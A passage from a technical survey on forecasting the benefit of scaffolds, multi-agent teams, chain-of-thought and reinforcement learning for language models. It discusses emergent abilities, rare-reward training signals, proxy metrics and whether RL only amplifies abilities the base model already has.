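In other studies of the same kind of task, elaborate scaffolds also helped weaker models more. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared results on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Replacing mini-SWE-agent with OpenHands, a more complex scaffold, added 13.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.5 for a stronger model. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports a similar pattern on a harder benchmark. OpenAI's Codex scaffold added 15 points over a plain command line for GPT-5.4-nano, 12 for GPT-5.4-mini and 4 for the full GPT-5.4. But it added 25 for the older GPT-5, so the size of the gain does not depend on the model's strength alone.

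On other tasks the pattern reverses. Hu and colleagues ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models with two scaffolds on three benchmarks. The complex scaffold mostly made up for weaknesses in the model when the task was to repair a known problem, but only the stronger models could use it reliably to write a whole program or solve an open-ended problem with an existing codebase.

Starace preregistered a prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, then tested three scaffolds with five models on GAIA, a benchmark of research and file-reading tasks. The prediction failed. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest difference between its best and worst scaffold, 28 points, when runs affected by a software fault were excluded. If those runs are counted as failures, the difference falls to 14 points, less than the 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Anthropic model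 in the study. The basic scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain some of the difference.

*Harness-Zero* (2026) describes a scaffold that harms weak models. One copy of a model proposes each action, and another copy reviews it and may replace it. Compared with an automatically designed scaffold made of ordinary code, this changed scores as follows:

| Model, from weakest to strongest | Change, percentage points |
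|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +1 |

The weakest model replaced 66% of the actions it reviewed and did more harm than good. An agent needs many successive actions to be right, so frequent bad edits can quickly ruin an attempt. A researcher who tested only the two weaker models would have rejected the method. Someone who looked at the trend might have guessed that the method would help stronger models, but not that the strongest would gain less than the second strongest.

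There are theoretical reasons to expect scaffolds to keep some value. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model may be able to carry out every step of a search procedure but unable to represent the whole procedure by itself. A scaffold that runs the search can then do something that a model of the same size cannot learn to do alone. How much this helps for a given task and model still has to be measured.

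A weak model's result can also change when someone builds a better scaffold for it. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes a way to automate this by having a stronger model design the scaffold. Its example is tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. If the new scaffold helps, a forecaster's data point for the weak model changes even though the model is the same.

Forecasts of rank may therefore be safer than forecasts of scores. Starace cites an evaluation by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which changing the scaffold made scores harder to predict but left the order of the agents stable. But *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) reports a survey of 66 combinations of model and scaffold that found cases in which one model beat another with one scaffold and lost to it with a different one.

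### A rule for teams of agents, and a test of it

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to find a general formula. They studied scaffolds in which several copies of a model work as a team, for example with one copy assigning work to the others. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using nine models and six benchmarks.

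The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, where agents can research different questions in parallel, the best kind of team raised the average score from 35% to 63%. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent.

The team then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the score from properties of the model, task and scaffold. The part that shows when more agents help is

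effect of more agents ∝ 0.040 − 0.236 × P

P is the accuracy of a single agent on the task, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero when P is 0.040 / 0.236, or 0.17, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 45%. The formula predicts that a team will help below that accuracy, and that the losses from coordination will outweigh the benefit above it.

The complete formula identified the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations left out of the fit, but it explained only 37% of the variation in their scores. A much simpler version using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%. The 45% crossing point is also less certain than it looks, because it depends heavily on the 0.040, whose 95% interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155.

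*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the rule in customer service, where an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. Yang and Shi preregistered the study and ran about 7,950 conversations with six models. A team of three agents did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent.

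In this experiment, the team's planning agent never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and about three quarters of its instructions to change a record were not carried out exactly as written. A team without these problems might have done better. Even so, the result shows how risky it is to assume that a rule about scaffolds from one kind of task holds for another.

Yang and Shi also point out a statistical problem in this line of work. The gain from a scaffold is the score with it minus the score without it. Suppose two models both have a true accuracy of 50% with and without a scaffold, but by chance they score 45% and 55% without it. If both score 50% with it, their apparent gains are +5 and −5 points. On a graph, the scaffold seems to help the model that looks weaker and harm the one that looks stronger.

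To avoid this, they measured each model's ability on different tasks from those used to calculate the gain. With that correction, the estimated slope was −0.41, with an interval from −1.51 to +0.68, so they could not tell whether the gain falls as models improve. Any study that ranks models by their score without the scaffold and finds a shrinking benefit needs the same check.

### Predicting which problems RL will fix

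Existing models can also help forecast RL. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, asked whether it is possible to predict which problems a model will get better at. Many groups have applied RL or related training to the same base models and published the results. Duan took 16 such runs on two base models with 1.5 billion parameters, trained two more by distillation, and tested all 18 on competition problems that the base models rarely solved. The gain on a problem is the increase in the share of attempts that succeed.

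Largely the same problems improved in separate runs on the same base model, even when different groups had used different methods. Duan estimated that a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of about 0.9 with each problem's average gain across runs. The usual predictors, such as how often the base model already solves the problem and the probability it assigns to a correct solution, fell well short of that.

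A better guide was simply to look at what an earlier run had fixed:

| Predictor of a new run's gains | First base model | Second base model |
|---|---|---|
| One earlier run by another group | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Best signal from the base model | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| One earlier run, with separate baselines | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Best signal from the base model, with separate baselines | 0.28 | 0.16 |

The numbers are rank correlations. The last two rows address a problem like the one Yang and Shi describe. If both runs' gains are measured from the same estimate of the base model's ability, an error in that estimate makes the gains look more alike than they are. Duan therefore used separate samples from the base model for each side of the comparison. The earlier run was still the better predictor, but by a smaller margin.

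Correlations between 0.28 and 0.37 are useful for choosing training problems, though they leave most of the variation unexplained. They are little help in predicting how large the total improvement will be. The two base models also improved on rather different problems, with a correlation of only 0.25 between their gains, so an earlier run on one base model would be a poor guide to which problems a new one will improve on.

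Duan's comparison of scores and gains is also relevant to observational scaling laws. Signals available before training explained 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in the models' final accuracy, but only 30% and 24% of the predictable variation in their gains. Final scores are easy to predict because strong models tend to stay strong. Accurately forecasting scores with a technique is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the forecast of the technique's benefit is accurate.

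### Predicting the effect of a new reward

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, go further and try to predict the trained model itself. Suppose a developer has already trained several copies of one base model with RL, each for a different reward, such as correct answers or short answers. The method combines them to imitate a model trained for a new reward, without any new RL:

log p_new = log p_base + Σ αₖ × (log pₖ − log p_base)

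Here p_base is the probability that the base model gives the next token, and pₖ is the probability from the k-th trained copy. Each bracket shows how far RL moved that copy from the base model, and the weight αₖ sets how much of that movement to include. The software then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If one copy makes a token twice as likely and another leaves it unchanged, weights of 0.5 each make it about 1.4 times as likely before rescaling.

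To find the weights, the researchers score a small set of sample answers with the new reward and fit those scores to the movements of the trained copies. They then measure how well the fit predicts the scores of other answers. This coverage score indicates in advance whether the existing copies contain what the new reward requires.

The method works best when the new reward is a mixture of the old ones. For mixtures of correctness and length on mathematics problems, the predicted accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the accuracy RL produced, and the predicted average length was within 15 tokens. For rewards that were not mixtures, the coverage score helped identify unreliable predictions. Of the 23 predictions with good coverage, 3 failed badly, compared with 15 of the 27 with poor coverage. Increasing the strength of the combination did not fix the predictions with poor coverage.

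The language experiments used base models with only 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, and Hamidieh and colleagues have not tested larger models or longer RL. The copies must also share a base model. So the method can save a developer many RL runs on a model that already exists, but it doesn't predict how much RL would improve a stronger one.

### Techniques that nobody has tried

All of these methods need some models that already use the technique, so they seem least useful before any exist, when a forecast would be most valuable. In 2021, for example, there were no chain-of-thought scores to fit a curve to, and before the first reasoning models there were no RL runs to base a forecast on.

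People who favour this approach can reply that the missing data is easy to produce, because researchers can apply a new technique to existing models immediately. For a prompt or a scaffold, the only cost is running the models. Ruan and colleagues selected 12 of the 47 weaker models in their study and found these were enough to reproduce the main trends for chain-of-thought and self-consistency. They also published lists of suitable models for different budgets, including one with no model above 7 billion parameters.

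Forecasting from existing models works well for techniques that leave the model's parameters alone. The forecaster doesn't have to wait for other people to adopt a technique, and gets many more data points than a single model family would provide. It works less well for RL, because the researcher has to train every model. Tan's team did this for seven Qwen2.5 models, and even then needed a measurement from the largest to predict its score. Duan's results suggest that RL runs on older base models would help only a little, at least for predicting which problems a new base model will learn to solve.

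The reply also assumes that some existing models are strong enough to benefit. If all of them fall below the threshold, even a dozen models will give only results near zero, and the two fitted curves will show no difference in slope. A forecaster can reduce this risk by including the strongest models available and those with unusual training, such as the Phi and DeepSeek-Coder models that responded early to chain-of-thought. That brings the approach closer to the view that forecasts must start near the frontier, but the forecaster only has to run the frontier models, not train them.

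## Whether the threshold is real or success is too rare to measure

Results near zero from every existing model could mean that the technique does nothing for them, or that its effect is too small or too rare to detect. Much of the disagreement between people who would start with near-frontier models and people who would use small ones is about which of these is more common.

### How rare rewards hide progress

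Reasoning RL learns nothing from a question when all the sampled answers receive the same reward. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and the training software samples G answers independently. All of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, and all are right with probability p^G. The chance that the group contains both right and wrong answers, and so gives a learning signal, is

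s = 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this formula and notes that s is about G × p when p is small. The table shows s for groups of 16. The last column is the expected number of useful groups in a short trial of 100 steps with 128 questions per step, assuming p is the same for every question and stays fixed.

| Chance of a correct answer, p | Groups with a signal, s | Useful groups out of 12,800 |
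|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.0016% | 0.2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 20 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 1,900 |
| 0.05 | 56% | 7,200 |

A model in the top row would probably learn nothing during the trial, while one in the bottom row would have plenty of successes to learn from. Yet p may have risen steadily, perhaps tenfold from each base model to the next. RL then widens the differences, because every success it reinforces makes the next one more likely. On a chart of final scores, the technique seems to start working suddenly, even though the base models improved smoothly. DeepSeek's runs on smaller models may have failed because successes were too rare to learn from.

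A model's average score doesn't determine how much training signal it will get. Suppose it makes a group of 16 attempts at each question. If it always solves 1% of the questions and never solves the rest, no group is useful. If it solves every question 1% of the time, about 15% of groups are useful. Real training sets lie somewhere in between. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports a run with groups of 16 in which nearly 45% of groups were entirely wrong early in training and about 35% at the end.

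Some of the lost signal comes from the training method. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) traces it to subtracting the group's average reward, which leaves no signal when every answer in the group is wrong. If each correct answer instead counts as +1 and each wrong one as −1, with no subtraction, a group of failures still changes the model. But the model learns only what to avoid from sixteen failures, which may not help much when there are many more wrong answers than right ones.

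Another remedy is to start the model partway through a correct solution. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) describes a controller that adjusts how much of the solution the model receives until the model succeeds at a chosen rate. On a set of hard problems, a model trained with standard RL solved only about 35% within 16 attempts. With the controller, the model could learn from many of the problems that had given no signal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise shows that making a borderline problem solvable for the model is enough to restore some signal.

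These methods let an experimenter study RL on a model that would otherwise almost never earn a reward. But the partial solutions have to come from people or a stronger model, and the gain from training with them is not a forecast of the gain without them.

### How long tasks make success rise steeply

The success rate p can itself rise very quickly. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability r, and one mistake ruins the attempt. The chance of success is then rⁿ. With 50 steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 61% of the time.

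The same arithmetic shows how chain-of-thought can switch from hurting to helping as a model's per-step reliability rises. Suppose a model gets 10% of eight-step word problems right when it answers immediately. Reasoning lowers that score to 1.7% if per-step reliability is 0.60, and raises it to 43% if reliability is 0.90. The two methods score equally at 0.75. Google's researchers saw this kind of reversal in 2022, when worked solutions hurt most small models and helped large ones. If they had graded the individual steps, they might have found a steadier improvement.

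For agents, consider a scaffold that catches and corrects half of a model's mistakes, whichever model it runs. On a 50-step task it has these effects:

| Per-step reliability without the scaffold | Success without it | Success with it | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.001% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 7.7% | 7 |
| 0.97 | 22% | 47% | 25 |
| 0.99 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| 0.999 | 95% | 98% | 2 |

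The scaffold does the same thing in every row, but a researcher who looked only at task scores would find a threshold, a rapid rise and then a decline. Scaffolds help weak models more in some studies and strong models more in others, and part of this disagreement could come from measuring different parts of the curve.

If developers also train the agent with RL, the two effects combine. Without the scaffold, raising per-step reliability from 0.80 to 0.90 increases the share of useful groups of 16 from 0.02% to 8%.

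Real tasks don't fit this arithmetic exactly, because an agent can recover from some errors, and a single misunderstanding at the start may spoil everything after it. The arithmetic shows how a smooth improvement can look like a threshold, but it doesn't prove that any particular threshold arose this way.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have debated such patterns for years under the name "emergence". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They also applied the term to techniques that don't help, or do harm, until a model is large enough, which is nearly the definition of a base-dependent technique.

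The techniques began to help at very different scales. Training a model to write out its intermediate working improved eight-digit addition from about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute, in a model with 40 million parameters. Chain-of-thought began to help with word problems at about 10²³ FLOP. Fine-tuning on instructions made models with up to 8 billion parameters perform worse and helped only at about 10²³ FLOP, but another group soon got the same benefit in smaller models with a different architecture.

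Wei and his co-authors also described a failure that misled researchers. GPT-3 scored no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the cause. PaLM, a Google model of the same general type trained with about eight times as much compute, later did better than chance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the apparent jumps came mainly from the choice of metric. If an answer has L tokens and only a perfect match counts, accuracy is roughly the per-token accuracy raised to the power L, as in the many-step calculation. They tested GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict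 metric but used many more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the abilities that annotators had marked as emergent appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics.

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that a smooth measure matters if it lets researchers predict the score they care about, and that there was no substantial evidence that it could. The 2022 paper had tried this with six BIG-Bench tasks. The models' loss on the correct answers fell while accuracy was still near chance, but the loss did not indicate the scale at which accuracy would start to rise.

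*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, argues that success at a long reasoning task rises sharply even if each part of the task improves gradually, because many parts must go right together. In practice, though, researchers often don't know how to divide a task into these parts until somebody has solved it. It is easy to count the wrong digits in a sum, but much harder to say in advance which skills an unsolved research problem needs.

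The jump can remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two multiple-choice benchmarks began to improve once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. The turning point remained under two continuous measures, including the probability of the correct choice.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies a further complication with multiple-choice tests. A model can raise the probability of the right option from 20% to 30% and still choose a wrong one that has 35%. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options too.

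By contrast, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis of 1,186 public models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the classic sharp transition. But gradual improvement across many models doesn't guarantee a good forecast for any one task. Lourie and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

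Wei's test seems the right one for forecasting. A smooth curve drawn after a large model exists may explain a jump well, but it is useful for forecasting only if someone could have drawn it from the small models alone. Several groups have since tried to draw such curves from small models.

### Counting very rare successes

The most direct way to detect rare successes in a weak model is to keep sampling. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) let a model attempt each problem until it succeeded once or twice, up to a limit such as 100,000 attempts. If the second success comes on attempt 50,000, the estimated success rate is 2 / 50,000, or 0.004%. An ordinary test with one attempt per problem would almost certainly record zero.

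The team pretrained two series of models, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, and fitted this law:

P = exp(−c / N^α)

Suppose the success rate P follows P = exp(−c/N^α), where N is the number of parameters and c and α are fitted constants. If α is about 0.3, N^α doubles whenever N grows tenfold, so each tenfold increase replaces P with its square root. A success rate of 0.001% then rises to 0.3%, 5.6% and 24% over three tenfold increases. The first two rates are enough to estimate the others if they can be measured, although an ordinary test would show both of them as failure.

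Using only the smaller models, the team predicted the 2.4-billion-parameter model's score on a programming benchmark to within 0.05%. This is good evidence that a usable trend can exist below an apparent threshold. However, on some tasks performance accelerated faster than the formula allows, and the team found that multi-step reasoning did not explain this. The method also fails when guessing can succeed, as in multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide the small improvements.

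Sampling takes a lot of compute when success is rare enough. A model with 7 billion parameters uses about 2 × (7 × 10⁹) FLOP per generated token. If it writes 10,000 tokens per answer and succeeds once in a million attempts, ten successes on a single problem take about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is close to the compute Shen's team used to pretrain their mathematical language model. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) could not draw enough samples to measure success rates below 0.0001.

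No amount of sampling can show that a model's true success rate is zero. If the model fails n independent attempts in a row, a researcher can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. After 100,000 failures, it could still be nearly 0.003%. The difference between a rate of zero and one in a million may hardly matter in a short RL run with groups of 16, since neither gives a usable signal. But it matters a great deal to a forecaster, because a rate of one in a million can be part of a trend.

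### Judging a model by solutions it cannot write

A model that cannot solve a problem may still assign a higher probability to the correct solution than a weaker model does. Researchers can measure this by giving the model the solution and recording the probability it assigns to each successive token. This takes very little compute because the model doesn't have to generate anything.

The choice of solution matters. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) used reasoning traces written by frontier models, because these resemble pretraining text more closely than the terse answers in benchmarks do. Their method, rBridge, multiplies the small model's loss on each token by a weight based on the frontier model's probability for that token. The weight is meant to emphasise necessary reasoning steps over formatting and incidental wording.

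In their largest experiment, Koh's team followed models with 1, 13 and 32 billion parameters through training on increasing amounts of the same data. They tested how well a measurement on the 1-billion-parameter model tracked the larger model's accuracy on six benchmarks, including mathematics and programming.

| Measurement on the 1B model | Variation explained in the 13B model's accuracy | Variation explained in the 32B model's accuracy |
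|---|---|---|
| Its own accuracy | 30% | 31% |
| Loss on the benchmark's answers | 49% | 49% |
| Loss on frontier-model traces | 87% | 82% |
| rBridge | 87% | 83% |

The traces account for nearly all of the improvement, and the weights add little. The small model's accuracy on MATH500 drifted down as training continued, while its loss on solutions to the same problems fell smoothly. So a small model can provide information about reasoning that its accuracy doesn't show.

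But this experiment used one body of training data, so it shows how performance changes as training continues but doesn't rank datasets. The evidence on ranking comes from smaller models. rBridge used models of under 100 million parameters to predict how 25 datasets would rank for a 1.2-billion-parameter model on tests of school science and common sense. It ordered about 81% of pairs correctly and used at least 100 times less compute than the alternatives. At 7 billion parameters, rBridge compared only two datasets. Its predictions for the new dataset were within 1.5 percentage points on four benchmarks and almost 10 points off on the fifth.

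Results for rBridge were less favourable when Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tried to rank 18 reasoning models on difficult benchmarks. The models came from several families and had 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The rank correlation between rBridge and the models' actual scores was 0.33, slightly worse than the 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. Koh's team had not designed rBridge to compare models with such different training, but a forecaster who wants to use existing models has to make that kind of comparison.

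Patel's team raised the correlation to 0.81 by combining 80 statistics, such as how often the expert's next token was among the model's top few choices and how uncertain the model was. They learned the weights from some benchmarks and models, then measured the correlation on benchmarks they had left out. In a separate test, their statistics predicted accuracy later in training, at up to 18 times more compute, with about half the error of existing methods.

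Both methods depend partly on stronger models. Koh's method needs a strong model's traces and token probabilities, plus at least one large training run to relate the small model's loss to the larger model's accuracy. Patel's method needs only the text of a good solution for each problem, which human experts could write, although the 18-model test used traces from strong open models. Patel's method also needs models that already have meaningful scores on related tasks. Someone forecasting chain-of-thought in 2021 could have collected human solutions but would have had far fewer such scores.

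Neither method directly forecasts the gain from a technique. Koh's team predicted the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter model about as well after SFT as before it, but predicting a final score is easier than predicting an improvement, as Duan found for RL.

### Moving the threshold with fine-tuning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to locate a threshold using only models below it. They noticed that fine-tuning a model on a task lets weaker models succeed at it, and that more fine-tuning data moves the threshold further down. Their method uses this movement to estimate where the threshold lies without fine-tuning:

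1. Collect checkpoints from the pretraining of a weak model, all of which score near chance when prompted with a few examples.
2. Fine-tune each checkpoint on different amounts of data for the task, and measure its score.
3. For each amount of data, find the pretraining loss at which scores begin to rise.
4. Fit a curve to these points and extend it down to the few examples in a prompt. The result is the predicted threshold for prompted models.

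The formulas for the third and fourth steps are

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

L is the model's pretraining loss, and E is the loss below which the score starts to rise. B is the score before that point, A sets the steepness of the rise, and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. The remaining constants come from the fit.

The first formula describes a sharp threshold, and results from models below that threshold cannot show where it is. Snell's team addresses this by lowering the threshold until the available models reach it and tracking how it moves.

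They fitted the curves to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, an open model, and checked the predictions against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the strongest checkpoints to see how early they could have made the forecast.

| Benchmark | Subject | How far ahead, in pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
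| MMLU | Knowledge in 57 subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Grammar | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 1.9 times |

This forecast uses models with almost no success at the task, but it doesn't reach far ahead. Snell and colleagues contrast it with OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4, which extrapolated by a factor of about 1,000 on tasks where smaller models already had some success. An error of 0.1 in loss can also correspond to a large difference in model size. The team predicted that Llama 2 models would begin to solve difficult programming problems at a loss about 0.15 lower than that of the 70-billion-parameter version. They estimated that this would take 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They could not check the prediction because Meta released no Llama 2 model of that size.

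The method relies least on stronger models, since the fine-tuning data came from the benchmarks themselves. It still requires examples of the task, and Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. Koh's team found that a small model's accuracy after fine-tuning explained only 29% of the variation in a 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy. They used the fine-tuned scores directly, without the extrapolation in the fourth step, so they didn't test the full method.

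The shifting threshold is consistent with the contrasting results from small models fine-tuned on 29 reasoning traces and on 800,000. A forecaster could vary the number of traces between these two numbers and see how the threshold for benefit moves.

### Sudden learning within a training run

Some jumps are real changes in the model. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied models with 14 to 410 million parameters. At each size, they used ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. A smoother metric can't remove this jump, because the probability itself changed abruptly.

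The leap happened when the model learned which earlier tokens to use. A transformer's attention heads determine how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. Copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the leap into the checkpoint just before it recovered most of the missing ability.

Models learned the task at widely different times from run to run, and some of the smaller ones never learned it. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten runs succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters. A researcher with one run per size could have seen a sharp threshold or a gradual trend, depending on luck.

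Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found the same thing in hundreds of runs tested on addition problems longer than those in training. At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that had learned the general method and one that had not, even when the team used a continuous measure of error. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped once successes outnumbered failures. To forecast a larger model's performance, researchers would have to repeat each small run many times to estimate both the chance of success and how well successful runs perform.

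Zhao's experiments also showed a true threshold. Models with one layer never learned to add longer numbers at any width the team tried, while some with three layers did. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes another task that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. But in the addition experiments, the minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so the scale at which an ability usually appears may be much larger than the scale it requires.

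Poor training settings can also create a false threshold. Lourie and colleagues found that about 8% of the settings they tried brought a 4-million-parameter model close to its best loss, compared with 28% for a 134-million-parameter model. A researcher who tries four random settings at each size has a 28% chance of finding a good one for the small model and a 73% chance for the larger one.

Even a sudden change can have an early sign. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. An attention head that looks back one token forms before a model learns to continue repeated patterns. The time this head formed predicted when each model would gain the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977 and a typical lead time of about 15% of the training run.

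Howe then designed an artificial language in which the same head was useful for another reason. The warning sign appeared in all ten runs that could not learn the ability. Requiring another part of the mechanism to be present as well removed these false positives. Such forecasts depend on knowing how an ability forms, and reasoning in a large model is far more complicated than continuing a pattern.

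### What would show a true discontinuity

For reasoning RL, a researcher could separate rare rewards from a real threshold by choosing problems for each base model so that all the models start with the same success rate. If that rate were between 10% and 30%, at least 81% of groups of 16 samples would give a signal, however weak the model. If RL then helped weak and strong models about equally, the threshold seen on harder problems would come mainly from rare rewards. If the weak models gained nothing despite frequent rewards, they would lack something that more sampling could not provide.

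The smooth gains in the chess experiments suggest the first outcome but don't settle the question, because every model attempted puzzles of the same difficulty.

For chain-of-thought and agents, the corresponding test is to measure how reliably models complete individual steps, across a finely spaced series of base models. A true discontinuity would be a large jump in that reliability between two models with almost the same pretraining loss. The jump would have to appear in repeated training runs and persist with well-chosen settings and enough samples to detect very low success rates. If reliability rose gradually while the benefit of the technique jumped, forecasters could still extrapolate from the trend in reliability.

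## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or amplifies existing ones

A forecaster who knows that a base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts still has to judge how RL will change that success rate. Some researchers think reasoning RL only makes a model more likely to give correct answers that its base model already gives occasionally. Others think it can also produce abilities that the base model lacked. If RL only amplifies existing abilities, forecasters can find the most it could achieve by sampling the base model many times, without running RL.

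### How sampling could replace an RL run

Suppose a base model solves problem i with probability pᵢ. If RL only amplifies existing abilities, it can raise pᵢ towards 1 wherever pᵢ is above zero, but it can't solve problems where pᵢ is zero. The highest pass@1 that RL could reach is then the share of problems with pᵢ above zero, which the base model's pass@k approaches as k grows.

Suppose a base model is tested on 100 problems and solves 20 of them on 80% of attempts, 40 on 2% of attempts, and 40 never. Its pass@1 is about 17% and its pass@256 is about 60%. A forecaster who believed that RL only amplifies existing abilities would predict that RL could raise pass@1 a lot, but not above 60%.

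Sampling also takes less compute than RL. Sampling 1,024 times on each of 100 problems generates about 100,000 answers, whereas one of the RL runs by Cheng and colleagues generated about 1.6 million and also used them to update the model.

It is hard to choose k, the number of attempts. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would write a correct solution to any problem, and the bound would be 100%. The bound is informative only when k is realistic, and no theory determines what k should be.

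### Base models that catch up after many attempts

The best-known case for amplification is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It compared base models with RL-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, sampling up to k = 1,024 answers per problem. The base models for mathematics were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained versions came from public projects that had applied RL directly to these base models.

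With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. One RL-trained model led by nearly 30 points with one attempt but fell behind as the number of attempts grew. During training, the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

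Yue and colleagues conclude that RL concentrates a model's answers on lines of reasoning that have earned rewards. This helps when the favoured reasoning is right, but the model may stop trying less common approaches that other problems need.

A model that guesses often enough will sometimes hit the right number, so lucky guesses could produce the same pattern. To check, the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, it did so for 5 of 6, excluding an ambiguous case. Results were similar in programming, where a solution is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

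The team also found that the base models could plausibly have generated the RL-trained models' solutions. Six RL algorithms performed about equally well, and all left pass@1 far below the base model's pass@256. Distillation, by contrast, let models solve problems that the base model could not, so the proposed bound applies only to RL.

These results describe the public RL runs of early 2025, most of them short by later standards. The programming run, for example, lasted 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues suggest that more RL, or RL where the model interacts with an environment over many turns, might do more to add abilities.

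Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that prolonged RL does take models beyond the abilities of their base. The gains were clearest on puzzles that the starting model was bad at. But that model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, so the experiment doesn't cleanly compare an RL-trained model with an untouched base model.

### Learning to solve problems with no initial success

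A stricter test needs problems that the starting model never solves and cannot have seen in pretraining. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) bases such problems on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The team invented a programming language for these factories and wrote new puzzles in it. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept any tape that contains a particular sequence of colours.

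Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in this family in 128 attempts each. The team then tried three ways of training it on 742 similar puzzles:

1. With a reward only for programs that passed every test, the model learned nothing.
2. With a reward for the share of tests passed, it improved for about 100 steps and then stalled. Fewer than 0.01% of its programs were fully correct.
3. With the partial reward first and the strict reward afterwards, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct for about 450 more steps. The success rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

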